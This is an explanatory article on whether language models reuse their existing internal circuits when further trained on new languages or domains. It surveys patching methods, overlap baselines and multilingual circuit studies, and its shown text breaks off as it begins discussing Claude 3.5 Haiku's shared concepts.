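# Reuse of existing circuits when language models learn new languages and domains

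## What does it mean for a model to reuse its circuits?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The first round of training takes trillions of words and a great deal of money, so a developer who wants a model for Arabic, program code or medical records usually takes a finished model and trains it further on the new kind of text. According to one account, circuit reuse, the model then processes the new text with mechanisms it already had. According to rival accounts, the further training adds parts to those mechanisms or creates a second set alongside them.

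In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic asked whether its Claude models contain a separate "French Claude" running alongside a Chinese one, or whether the languages share a core. If they share a core, a skill that a model learns in English should be available in French with no further work. Otherwise, developers have to teach and test each skill in every language.

### From tokens to circuits

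A model has to complete the sentence "The opposite of small is" with "big", and its French counterpart, "Le contraire de petit est", with "grand".

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies fit some languages much better than others. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and its partners, reports that the widely used cl100k tokenizer needs an average of 4.17 tokens per Arabic word, compared with 1.86 for the Jais tokenizer.

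Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it inside the network. In the Jais model with about 7 billion parameters the list is 4,096 numbers long. Every position in the sentence then carries a list of that length through a stack of layers (36 in this model), and this running list is the residual stream. A layer never replaces the stream. It adds to it, in two steps:

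h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer. The equations leave out some rescaling. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, describes the stream as a shared communication channel that, at any depth, equals the original embeddings plus everything earlier components have added. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can isolate what a single component contributes.

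Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several parallel heads, each of which computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and writes the weighted sum of the values into the stream. For example, a head at the word "is" can fetch information from the word "small" just before it. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It projects the stream into a much larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each number there (these numbers are the neurons), and projects the result back. After the last layer, an output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the scores become probabilities.

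A model's weights are the entries of its matrices, and they stay the same from one sentence to the next. Its activations are the values the network computes for a particular sentence. Further training changes the weights, but the question of reuse is mostly about which activations produce the model's output.

A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing. Anthropic reported features in the middle layer of an earlier model, Claude 3.0 Sonnet, that respond to a particular city or person, whether named in any of many languages or shown in a picture. Single neurons are often less specific and may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features must overlap.

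A circuit is a small set of connected components that together produce a given behaviour. In the running example, early layers might turn "small" into a feature for smallness. A head then carries that feature to the last position, an MLP block combines it with a feature for oppositeness to produce a feature for largeness, and the final layers turn largeness into "big". In French, the middle of this circuit could be the same heads and neurons, with only the early and final layers working differently. It could also be a different set of components that does the same job, and the output, "grand", would be the same in either case.

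In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced a circuit in Llama-7B, an English-centred model from Meta, that works out which object a text has placed in which box. The circuit consists of 72 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. These heads form four groups, which pass along the location of the right box until the last group retrieves the object's name.

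### Continued pretraining, perplexity and replay

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that it gives more probability to each token that actually comes next. Continued pretraining repeats this process on a large body of new text. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, distinguish it from older work on sequential learning because the model adapts to a stream of unlabelled documents rather than to one labelled task after another.

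Instruction tuning instead teaches a model to answer requests, where a model that has only been pretrained would continue the text. Its training data are requests paired with good replies. The objective is still next-token prediction, but developers typically compute the loss only on the reply, as *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes.

Continued pretraining has also usually used more data than instruction tuning. It runs to billions of tokens. The corpus behind *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) holds 100 billion for each of five languages, and the main stage of *Jais 3* used 201.5 billion. For instruction tuning, developers have often used only thousands of examples. But the gap is narrowing, and the Jais team tuned its models on 22.2 million examples, or 40.8 billion tokens. The form of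 the data and the part of it that counts towards the error now distinguish the two methods more reliably than size does.

Progress in pretraining is commonly reported as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) ).

The quantity inside the brackets is the average cross-entropy loss, which is also the training objective. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. In some experiments, Marek and colleagues train small models on English until the loss falls to 3.2, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 24.5. Because the average is over tokens, perplexities from different tokenizers aren't directly comparable. The distortion is large for Arabic, where token counts can differ by a factor of two between tokenizers.

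Training on new text alone tends to damage a model's existing abilities. The standard remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old kind of data into the new. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), another survey of continual learning, explains that as long as old text keeps appearing in training, an update that ruins the model's handling of it immediately raises the error. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, measure the amount of replay by ρ, the fraction of training steps spent on old data. If the amount of new data is fixed, replay multiplies the number of steps by 1/(1−ρ), so the 25% share in *Jais 3* lengthens training by a third.

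Replay can use text other than the original training data. When Kotha and Liang trained a Llama model on Basque, they replayed a public web corpus because Meta had not released the original data, and Marek and colleagues sample replay text from the model itself. Replay protects the old circuits whatever the source of the text, but the model may or may not use them for the new language.

### Reuse, extension and parallel machinery

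Prakash and colleagues asked whether a model contains the same box-tracking circuit after further training or a different one. When a model learns a new language or domain, it helps to distinguish three outcomes.

An adapted model reuses a circuit when it handles new data with mechanisms it already had, perhaps strengthened or fed with new inputs. For example, if a model with an English circuit for opposites learns French, it reuses that circuit when French tokens acquire embeddings that activate the existing features for smallness and oppositeness, and the rest of the circuit runs as before. It extends the circuit if it keeps the old components and adds new ones, such as heads that make the adjective agree with a French noun. It builds parallel machinery if it learns a separate French circuit for opposites that duplicates the English one.

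In ordinary training, a "new" component is an existing head or neuron that used to contribute little to the behaviour and now contributes a lot, because the network does not normally grow during continued pretraining. Some methods do add modules for each task, and Hou and colleagues list progressive networks among them, but those methods keep tasks separate by design. The three outcomes also apply to one behaviour at a time, so a model could reuse its arithmetic circuits and build separate ones for French verb endings.

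Researchers should find different results under each outcome. In the table, the interface layers are the first and last layers, which turn a language's tokens into shared representations and back. The last column concerns layer reversion, restoring chosen layers of an adapted model to their values before adaptation.

| | Overlap between old and new circuits | Where weights change | Transfer of old skills | Effect of restoring the old middle layers |
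|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | High, except at the interface layers | Mainly embeddings and interface layers, with some strengthening elsewhere | Immediate, once the new inputs reach the old circuit | Small: the new language loses only the strengthening |
| Extension | The old circuit sits inside a larger new one | Also wherever the added components are | Partial: the old circuit's share carries over | Performance drops to what the old circuit manages alone |
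| Parallel machinery | Low, although both circuits do the same job | Throughout, including the middle layers | Little: training must supply each skill again | Severe for the new language, slight for the old |

The second column needs adjusting for specialist text in a language the model already knows. An English medical corpus adds few new tokens and no new grammar, so even if the model reuses its circuits, there is less reason to expect the changes to be concentrated at the interface.

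None of these signs is decisive alone. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares models before and after a change of training objective. It measures overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either, and treats a high score as reuse. But the same score can describe different changes. If the new circuit keeps all 50 of the old circuit's connections and adds 50 more, the score is 0.5. The score is also 0.5 if each circuit has 75 connections and they share 50, but only in the first case does the new circuit contain the whole of the old one. Apparent transfer can mislead as well. About 15% of the main training mixture in *Jais 3* is reasoning material translated into Arabic, so an Arabic model that reasons well may have learned to do so from Arabic text. Distinguishing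 these outcomes requires experiments that intervene on the components themselves.

### When reuse is likely

Researchers have proposed several conditions under which further training should reuse existing circuits. The most obvious is that the new data require the same computation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask whether a model uses the same circuit where English and Chinese share a grammatical process, and different circuits where the processes differ. For example, English marks the past tense on the verb and Chinese does not, so a past-tense circuit has no obvious use in Chinese.

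Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) formalise this idea in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. Let f be a computation the model can already perform, and let g be a modification that training adds on top of it. The existing ability is relevant to the new task if applying g to f gives the right output on the training examples. It is strongly relevant if the combination also works on everything else the task could include, and weakly relevant if it works only on the training examples. For example, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant to continuing a film review with the same sentiment, while spotting words like "not" is only weakly relevant, because such words often appear in bad reviews but can also appear in good ones.

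The old ability should also be strong. Jain and colleagues trained small models to count letters and varied how often the letter that mattered later appeared in pretraining, from 0.1% of the cases to 30%. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) raises a serious objection to generalising from cases where the ability was already strong. It argues that conclusions about fine-tuning merely enhancing old mechanisms may not carry over to practice, where a model is trained on a task because it starts out poor at it. A model that barely knows Basque is closer to this practical case than one that already reads French.

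Training should stay close to the starting weights. The main way to control this is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Jain and colleagues restrict their claims to rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than those of pretraining. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) warns that large rates are likely to distort the model's features so much that its pretraining is of little further use. A low rate doesn't guarantee that the weights stay close, because continued pretraining takes many steps, and many small steps in one direction can move the weights as far as a few large ones.

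The last proposed condition is spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and argue that a model near its limit can take in new information only by overwriting old information. Many current models are trained on a lot of data for their size. The 7-billion-parameter Jais model started from a model already trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, or over 3,000 per parameter, while the range usually given for the most efficient use of computing power is 7 to 20. The effect of scarce capacity on reuse is less clear than its effect on forgetting. A full model may have to damage old circuits to make room, but it also has the least room for duplicate circuits, which should favour sharing.

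Developers can temporarily force a model to reuse its circuits by freezing its layers. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project covering 1,600 languages, did this with some models before their main training, updating only the token embeddings and the output matrix for 10,000 steps. Anything those models learned in that phase had to work through the existing layers. Ordinary continued pretraining lets the layers change too, so a model could then develop a second set of circuits.

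Languages and specialist domains are a hard test of circuit reuse because they can involve so much new training data. When a model sees only a few thousand examples, reuse is almost certain, because so little text could hardly build a language ability from scratch. Jain and colleagues' definition of relevance reflects this by requiring the new dataset to be far smaller than the original one. Kotha and Liang's Basque experiment also used relatively little data, with 200 million tokens for a model of 8 billion parameters, or one token for every 40 parameters. *Jais 3* used far more. Excluding replay, its main stage supplied about 151 billion tokens of mostly Arabic material, or nearly 22 per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model. By the usual rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model of the same size from scratch.

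## How can reuse be told apart from a second, parallel mechanism?

A reused circuit and a duplicate can give identical answers, so researchers have to find the circuit that produces the answers in each language and compare the two circuits. Errors in either step can make reuse look like a parallel mechanism, or the reverse.

### Finding a circuit

Most methods start from a pair of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the answer. In a standard task, indirect object identification (IOI), the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should answer "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer becomes "John". Because the prompts are otherwise the same, components that only handle general grammar should behave alike on both. Researchers usually measure the difference between the model's raw scores for "Mary" and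 "John".

Activation patching measures a component's causal effect by copying its activation from one run of a model into another. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues explain the method's three runs in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The model processes the clean prompt, then the corrupted one, and the researcher stores the activations. In the third run, the model processes one of the prompts again, but the researcher replaces a single component's activation with its value from the other prompt. If a corrupted value in the clean run makes the preference for "Mary", the clean prompt's answer, collapse, the component was necessary. If a clean value in the corrupted run restores that preference, the component was enough to carry the information.

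This needs a separate run for every component. The five models in Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks each, and over 200,000 neurons. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate:

effect of c ≈ (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂L/∂a_c

Here a_c is the activation of component c, x is the clean prompt, x′ is the corrupted prompt and L is the output score. The gradient ∂L/∂a_c is the change in the score per unit change in the activation. If corruption lowers an activation by 2 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is a drop of 1 in the score. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all components.

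The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation. It fails when the gradient is near zero at the clean activation but a larger change in the activation would affect the score. A common refinement, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component.

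Before treating a set of high-scoring edges as a circuit, researchers test its faithfulness. They leave the activations on those edges clean, corrupt everything else, and check whether the model still answers "Mary". In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

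The result of this test depends on which connections are kept. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that resembles a working one still needs to be tested. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes an automatically found IOI circuit that contained at least 90% of the known circuit's components but had a faithfulness of 0%.

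### Patching between a base model and an adapted one

An adapted model has the same layout as its base model, so researchers can also copy activations from one to the other, as Prakash and colleagues did in their study of box tracking. If the adapted model works normally with the base model's activations at a given location, further training has left that part of the computation compatible with the base model's.

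*Represented but misread* (2026) applies the method to OLMo 2, an open model, before and after instruction tuning. On the study's output score for textbook summaries, the base model scored −0.12 and the tuned model −0.50. Copying activations at the positions of the text did not transfer this difference at any of the 12 layers tested. Copying activations at the positions after the text did transfer it, and at layer 12 this moved the base model's score to −0.50. Tuning apparently left the model's representation of the text mostly unchanged and altered the processing that followed.

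In the same experiment on a second model, Apertus, copying the tuned model's activations into the base model moved its score to −0.48, although the tuned model itself scored only −0.04. The hybrid therefore behaved like neither model. When a hybrid fails, the cause may be mismatched parts rather than separate circuits. The same caution applies to layer reversion, which restores old weights instead of copying activations.

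### The same components or the same algorithm?

Two circuits can use the same components, or they can carry out the same steps. These are different claims, and neither implies the other.

Tigges and colleagues followed the Pythia models, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, through 300 billion tokens of pretraining. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the correct name in IOI after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which had continued sequences such as "11, 12", lost that role late in training as a different head took it over. Performance stayed roughly level throughout.

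The algorithm appears to have stayed the same even as the heads changed. At the end of training, it had three steps: some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention away from it, and a last group promotes the remaining name. For each step, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect ran through the expected heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they stayed stable across checkpoints in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers caution that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

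If a French-adapted model completes English opposites with different heads from its base model, the function may only have moved from one head to another. A parallel mechanism requires two sets of components at the same time, so comparing the English and French circuits inside the adapted model is more informative than comparing the model before and after adaptation.

Shared components can also be misleading evidence of reuse. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same name-copying head carried entirely different internal signals for differently worded prompts. A head that appears in both the English and the French circuit might therefore have a different function in each.

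### How much overlap is a lot?

The usual measure of overlap is the ratio of shared to total components that Kong and colleagues use, known as the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits in a 1,000-component model have 100 components each and share 60, their union has 140 components and the index is 60/140, or 0.43. Two random sets of that size would share about 10, for an index of 10/190, or 0.05. The circuits' index is about eight times what chance predicts, which looks like strong evidence of reuse.

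*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on correcting facts inside models, found that the circuits for 200 facts overlapped much more than random sets of components of the same size, and proposed reusing circuits from one fact to the next. But random sets are a weak baseline, because some components may be important for almost everything a model does.

Li and Subramani measured how weak it is. They studied two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of a science exam. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of components by attribution score. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

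They next ablated each circuit, meaning that they set its activations to zero, and measured the accuracy lost. Their specificity gap is the loss on a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. They repeated everything with single neurons in place of heads and MLP blocks. These are the results with EAP-IG:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
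|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Typical overlap between circuits of different tasks | 0.56 | Near zero |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 29.4 |

When circuits were defined as sets of attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating the circuit for science questions hurt addition about as much as ablating the addition circuit did. This seems to be mainly because each MLP block contains thousands of neurons with many uses. Of the 17 components shared by all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were MLP blocks. The Gemma models' circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, and their circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical.

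Neurons showed the opposite pattern. Ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also built circuits using sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break activations into features. These circuits were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples, so the trade-off remained. They did not test cross-layer transcoders, a related tool for tracing features through a model.

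The 0.43 overlap in the worked example is eight times the chance level but below the typical overlap between unrelated tasks, so it is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Overlap between an English circuit and a French one is evidence of *specific* reuse only if it exceeds the overlap between unrelated tasks in the same model. A lower score may still reflect reuse, but perhaps only of general-purpose parts that any text would need.

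The figure of 0.56 isn't a universal threshold. With relevance patching, another attribution method, the average overlap between tasks fell to about 0.38. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. A study therefore has to measure its own baseline, with the same model, method, unit and circuit size as its main comparison.

### When low overlap hides shared computation

Low overlap does not prove that two mechanisms are separate. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two sets of edges in GPT-2 that each solved IOI with 100% accuracy while the rest of the edges contributed nothing. One set had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%.

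Their search explicitly penalised overlap, so the result shows that alternatives exist, not that an ordinary search would find them. Ordinary searches are also noisy, so low overlap between circuits need not mean separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues had Pythia models copy sequences of words and extracted separate circuits for rare and common words. In the largest model, circuits for different frequencies overlapped by 0.37, almost as much as repeated extractions for the same frequency, which overlapped by 0.39. Edges found for only one frequency range also helped on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own.

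Chen and colleagues conclude that one model contains several valid mechanisms for a task, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues describe different samples of a single redundant mechanism. Under either reading, if English alone already yields several working circuits, a model that learns French did not necessarily build a new circuit just because its French circuit looks different.

Researchers can use a transfer test, in which they run the English circuit on French prompts and corrupt the rest of the model. They also need a baseline from pairs of English prompts, because a failed transfer to French is weak evidence of a second mechanism if transfer fails just as often within English. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares circuits for two examples of the same task in GPT-2. The circuits overlapped by 0.126, and when the researchers used the first example's circuit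 on the second, the model's preference for the right answer changed from 0.12 to −0.22.

### Can these methods detect a real change?

A method for detecting reuse needs to be tested on models known to use different mechanisms, to check that it does not find reuse everywhere. For such a test, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules, copying from the prompt under one cue and ignoring it to give a memorised answer under the other. Direct ablation confirmed that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the circuit comparison correctly found differences in both structure and function.

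Kong and colleagues test this on full-sized models. They study Dream and DiffuLLaMA, masked diffusion models that developers had built by further training Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. The original models predict text from left to right, while the new ones fill in masked words using the text on both sides. This change should leave some circuits useful and make others obsolete.

The researchers chose four tasks. A model can solve two of them from the preceding text: IOI and Greater-Than, which asks for a year later than a given one. The other two benefit from looking ahead. Countdown asks for an equation that reaches a target number, and semantic infilling asks for a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence. For each task, the researchers used 500 examples that both models in a pair answered correctly and compared the 1,000 edges with the highest attribution. They also calculated the average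 layer at which the important computation took place.

| Task | Edge overlap, Qwen/Dream | Average layer, Qwen → Dream | Edge overlap, LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-Than | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

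The change in depth matches the expected differences between tasks better than overlap alone does. In the Qwen pair, overlap was higher for semantic infilling than for IOI, although infilling was expected to change more. The computation moved 9 to 12 layers earlier for the two tasks that benefit from looking ahead, 4 to 6 layers earlier for Greater-Than, and slightly later for IOI.

The depth result for semantic infilling, however, depends on how many steps Dream takes to fill in the text. The main analysis used three steps and gave an average layer of 3.8, but with two or four steps the average was about 10.6. At 10.6, the shift is only three layers, which is smaller than the shift for Greater-Than. Countdown is therefore the only convincing case of large-scale reorganisation.

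Ablations support the findings for IOI and Countdown. Removing the edges the two models shared cut IOI accuracy to 28.1%, whereas removing an equal number of unshared edges left it at 92.4%. An overlap of 0.193 can thus include the edges that matter most. On Countdown, ablating selected early-layer components of the converted model reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while control ablations left it at 89.4%.

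The methods can evidently detect a drastic reorganisation. It is less certain that they could detect a second circuit for French, because learning a language changes the training task far less than learning to predict in any order does. It is also unclear from the Countdown result whether the old left-to-right circuit has disappeared or is still present but unused. Running the old edges inside the converted model would help answer this.

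### Controls for a convincing study

To test whether an English model adapted to Basque uses one circuit for subject–verb agreement in both languages, researchers should start with prompts that it answers correctly and with similar confidence in both. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are more common when a model has low confidence in its answer. A model that is weak in Basque could therefore have a scattered circuit that looks like a separate mechanism.

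Researchers should also search for circuits in each language separately. As *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out, the standard procedure for finding circuits returns one circuit for each dataset, so mixing English and Basque prompts would yield a single circuit even if the model had two.

Researchers then need two reference points to interpret the overlap between the languages. Repeated extractions from fresh English prompts show how much two circuits overlap when the task and language are identical. Comparing circuits for unrelated tasks shows how much they overlap when they share little except general-purpose parts. If the repeats overlap by 0.60 and the unrelated tasks by 0.55, any score for English and Basque would provide little evidence either way, and the researchers need finer units or a different test.

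Transfer tests should run in both directions, with circuits of equal size. In the largest Pythia model, Bayat Makou and colleagues' rare-word circuits reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but common-word circuits reached only 71.7% on rare ones, probably because the rare-word circuits were larger. If the sizes differ, researchers could mistake such an asymmetry for evidence of extension. They should also ablate the English circuit and compare the damage to Basque agreement with the damage to an unrelated Basque task. They should use more than one kind of ablation, because *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

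To learn what the Basque training changed, the researchers also need the base model. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable design. It ranks edges in a base model, tests the resulting circuit in the instruction-tuned version, and then does the reverse. If the old English circuit works in the adapted model on both English and Basque, that is strong evidence for reuse. If it works only on English, and a different circuit handles Basque but fails on English, a parallel mechanism becomes more likely. A Basque circuit that also works on English could be one of the redundant circuits the model had from the start.

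## Do the languages a model already knows share circuits?

Developers train many models on several languages from the start of pretraining. Shared circuits are easiest to look for in these models, because researchers can compare two languages that a model already handles well. Most of the direct evidence comes from these models rather than from models that learned a language later.

### English and Chinese in one model

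In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested BLOOM-560M, a small open multilingual model, on the indirect-object identification task (IOI) in English and Chinese. They used fifteen sentence templates, which ChatGPT translated and native speakers checked. The model ranked the correct name above the other one in 100% of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones, so poor performance in Chinese could not explain a difference between the circuits.

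The researchers first recorded which attention heads the model used. Their method, information flow routes, computes how much each head contributes to the residual stream without needing a corrupted prompt. For each head, they counted how often its contribution passed a fixed threshold over 50 prompts per language. The English and Chinese counts had a correlation of 0.72. As a control, they compared English IOI with an unrelated English verb-tense task and found a correlation of 0.48. Which heads the model used thus depended more on the task than on the language.

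They then used path patching, a form of activation patching that works backwards from the output, to determine what each head does. In both languages, the model followed the three-step algorithm that Tigges and colleagues found in the Pythia models, and mostly the same heads carried out each step.

The control may make this result look stronger than it is. Tasks that share a format tend to have similar circuits even when their content differs. Under one attribution method, Li and Subramani found overlaps of 0.46 to 0.86 between a task about the colours of objects and two sets of science questions, all of them multiple-choice. The Chinese IOI prompts keep the layout of the English ones, but the verb-tense prompts don't. A stricter control would use the same kind of sentence with a different question. The study also doesn't report how much the circuits from two separate batches of English prompts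 overlap, so it is unclear how far 0.72 falls short of the highest overlap one could expect.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise with the English-only GPT-2 small and the Chinese-only CPM, which have the same architecture but share no training data. Both had learned nearly the same algorithm, except that GPT-2 has some heads that push against the right name, while CPM instead has a head that suppresses the repeated name. Since separately trained models can learn the same steps, the evidence for sharing in BLOOM is that its languages use the same heads.

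### A step that only English needs

In a second task, Zhang and colleagues tested the past tense with prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which the model should complete with "walked". In the Chinese version, the verb has the same form in both sentences. They switched from BLOOM to Qwen2-0.5B for this task because it is better at Chinese.

Three heads in layer 21 copied the verb in both languages. Two heads in layer 19 favoured past-tense words, and the more closely studied of the two was often active in English but not in Chinese. The late MLP blocks, from layer 20 onwards, then helped to produce the right form of the verb. Ablating each group had these effects, where "places" refers to a word's rank among the model's predictions:

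| Ablated components | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | Past-tense verb falls 142 places, present-tense verb 221 | Verbs fall 202 places |
| Past-tense heads | Correct verb hardly moves, but the present-tense form rises 83 places | Correct verb rises 5 places |
| Late MLP blocks | Correct verb comes first in 18% of prompts, down from 58% | Correct verb comes first in 24% of prompts, down from 25% |

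Without the late MLP blocks, the model chose "walked" over "walk" in only 47% of the English prompts, which is about chance. It could still find the verb but could no longer inflect it. This looks like extension, with the components used for Chinese forming part of a larger English circuit that adds a step for the verb ending.

The Chinese result is less secure than the English one. Even the intact model ranked the right Chinese verb first in only about a quarter of the prompts. The past-tense heads also promoted Chinese verbs followed by 了, a particle that marks a completed action, so they seem to represent pastness in both languages. The Chinese prompts leave 了 out, and these heads might have taken part in Chinese as well if the prompts had required it. In the published version, Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to one language pair and a few phenomena.

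### Subject–verb agreement in 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, tested the same idea on far more languages. They studied how six models from five families (BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) make a present-tense verb agree with its subject. Of the 29 languages, 24 change the verb's ending with the subject in the cases tested. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish don't. In Swedish, for example, "speak" is "talar" whoever is speaking. English changes the verb only for "he", "she" or "it".

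Every prompt followed the pattern "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language, which the model should complete with "speaks". The researchers kept only verbs whose two forms differ in just the last token. For example, Spanish "meto" (I put) and "metes" (you put) qualify if the tokenizer splits them into "met" plus "o" or "es". They also dropped prompts the model got wrong.

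They then patched one attention head at a time from the run with the right subject into the run with the wrong one, and scored the effect in two ways.

Target-logit recovery is the rise in the raw score of the right ending:

M_target = average of [ score_patched(right) − score_corrupted(right) ]

Suppose the right ending is "es", and patching a head raises its score from 10 to 11. The recovery is 1. But the head may have raised the score of "o" by 1 as well, in which case it helps to predict a verb ending without helping to choose the correct one. Minimal-pair recovery removes such effects by looking only at the gap between the two endings. With Δ for the score of the right ending minus the score of the wrong one,

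M_pair = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

If the gap is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and patching one head raises the corrupted run's gap to 1, that head recovers 3/6, or half, of the preference. The second measure is stricter, but it can't be applied to Swedish, which has only one form, so the researchers used target-logit recovery whenever a comparison included languages without agreement.

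The researchers mapped how much each head matters for each language, then correlated these maps between languages within the same model. Under the minimal-pair measure, languages with agreement had an average correlation of 0.59 over 11,622 comparisons. The averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which grammatical persons the prompts contrasted. The standard deviation was 0.32, so some pairs of languages must share much less than the average suggests. Correlations were lower and more variable under target-logit recovery.

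The difference between groups of languages matters more than the average. The circuits for two languages with agreement resembled each other much more than either resembled the circuit for a language without it. All the prompts had the same format, so format alone can't explain this pattern, though it might explain the result of the IOI comparison.

English is the most useful case because it falls into both groups. Its map was closer to those of Spanish, Russian and the other languages with agreement when the prompt called for "speaks" than when it called for plain "speak". This happened in all six models, though the shift was small in Mistral and Llama 2. Language, vocabulary and template stayed the same, and only the need for an ending changed. Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends on the grammatical operation the model must perform, not on the language of the prompt.

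Part of the contrast may arise because Swedish verbs don't agree with their subjects. If the answer is "talar" for every subject, the clean and corrupted prompts have the same correct token, and patching has little to restore. A map of such small effects is mostly noise, so it won't correlate with other maps. The low similarity would then reflect the absence of agreement in Swedish. That still fits the conclusion about operations, but it isn't evidence that the model uses a different circuit for Swedish.

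The researchers also asked whether the shared heads do the same job in each language. For each important head, they recorded how much attention went to the pronoun, to the verb's infinitive and to everything else. When a head was important in two languages, its two attention profiles had a similarity of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a profile has only three entries and "everything else" usually dominates. Even the average profiles for languages with and without agreement, which the researchers treat as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. The better evidence is that heads directed 29% of their attention to the pronoun in languages with agreement and 18% in languages without it.

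The study doesn't compare its correlation of 0.59 with one for an unrelated task in the same language. Li and Subramani's typical overlap of 0.56 can't serve as that baseline, because it measures the shared members of two sets rather than a correlation. The study also covers only attention heads. In Zhang and colleagues' past-tense task, the most clearly English-only step ran through MLP blocks, so a study of heads could miss the very parts that differ between languages.

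### Shared concepts and shared facts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP blocks using 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced which features influenced the answer.

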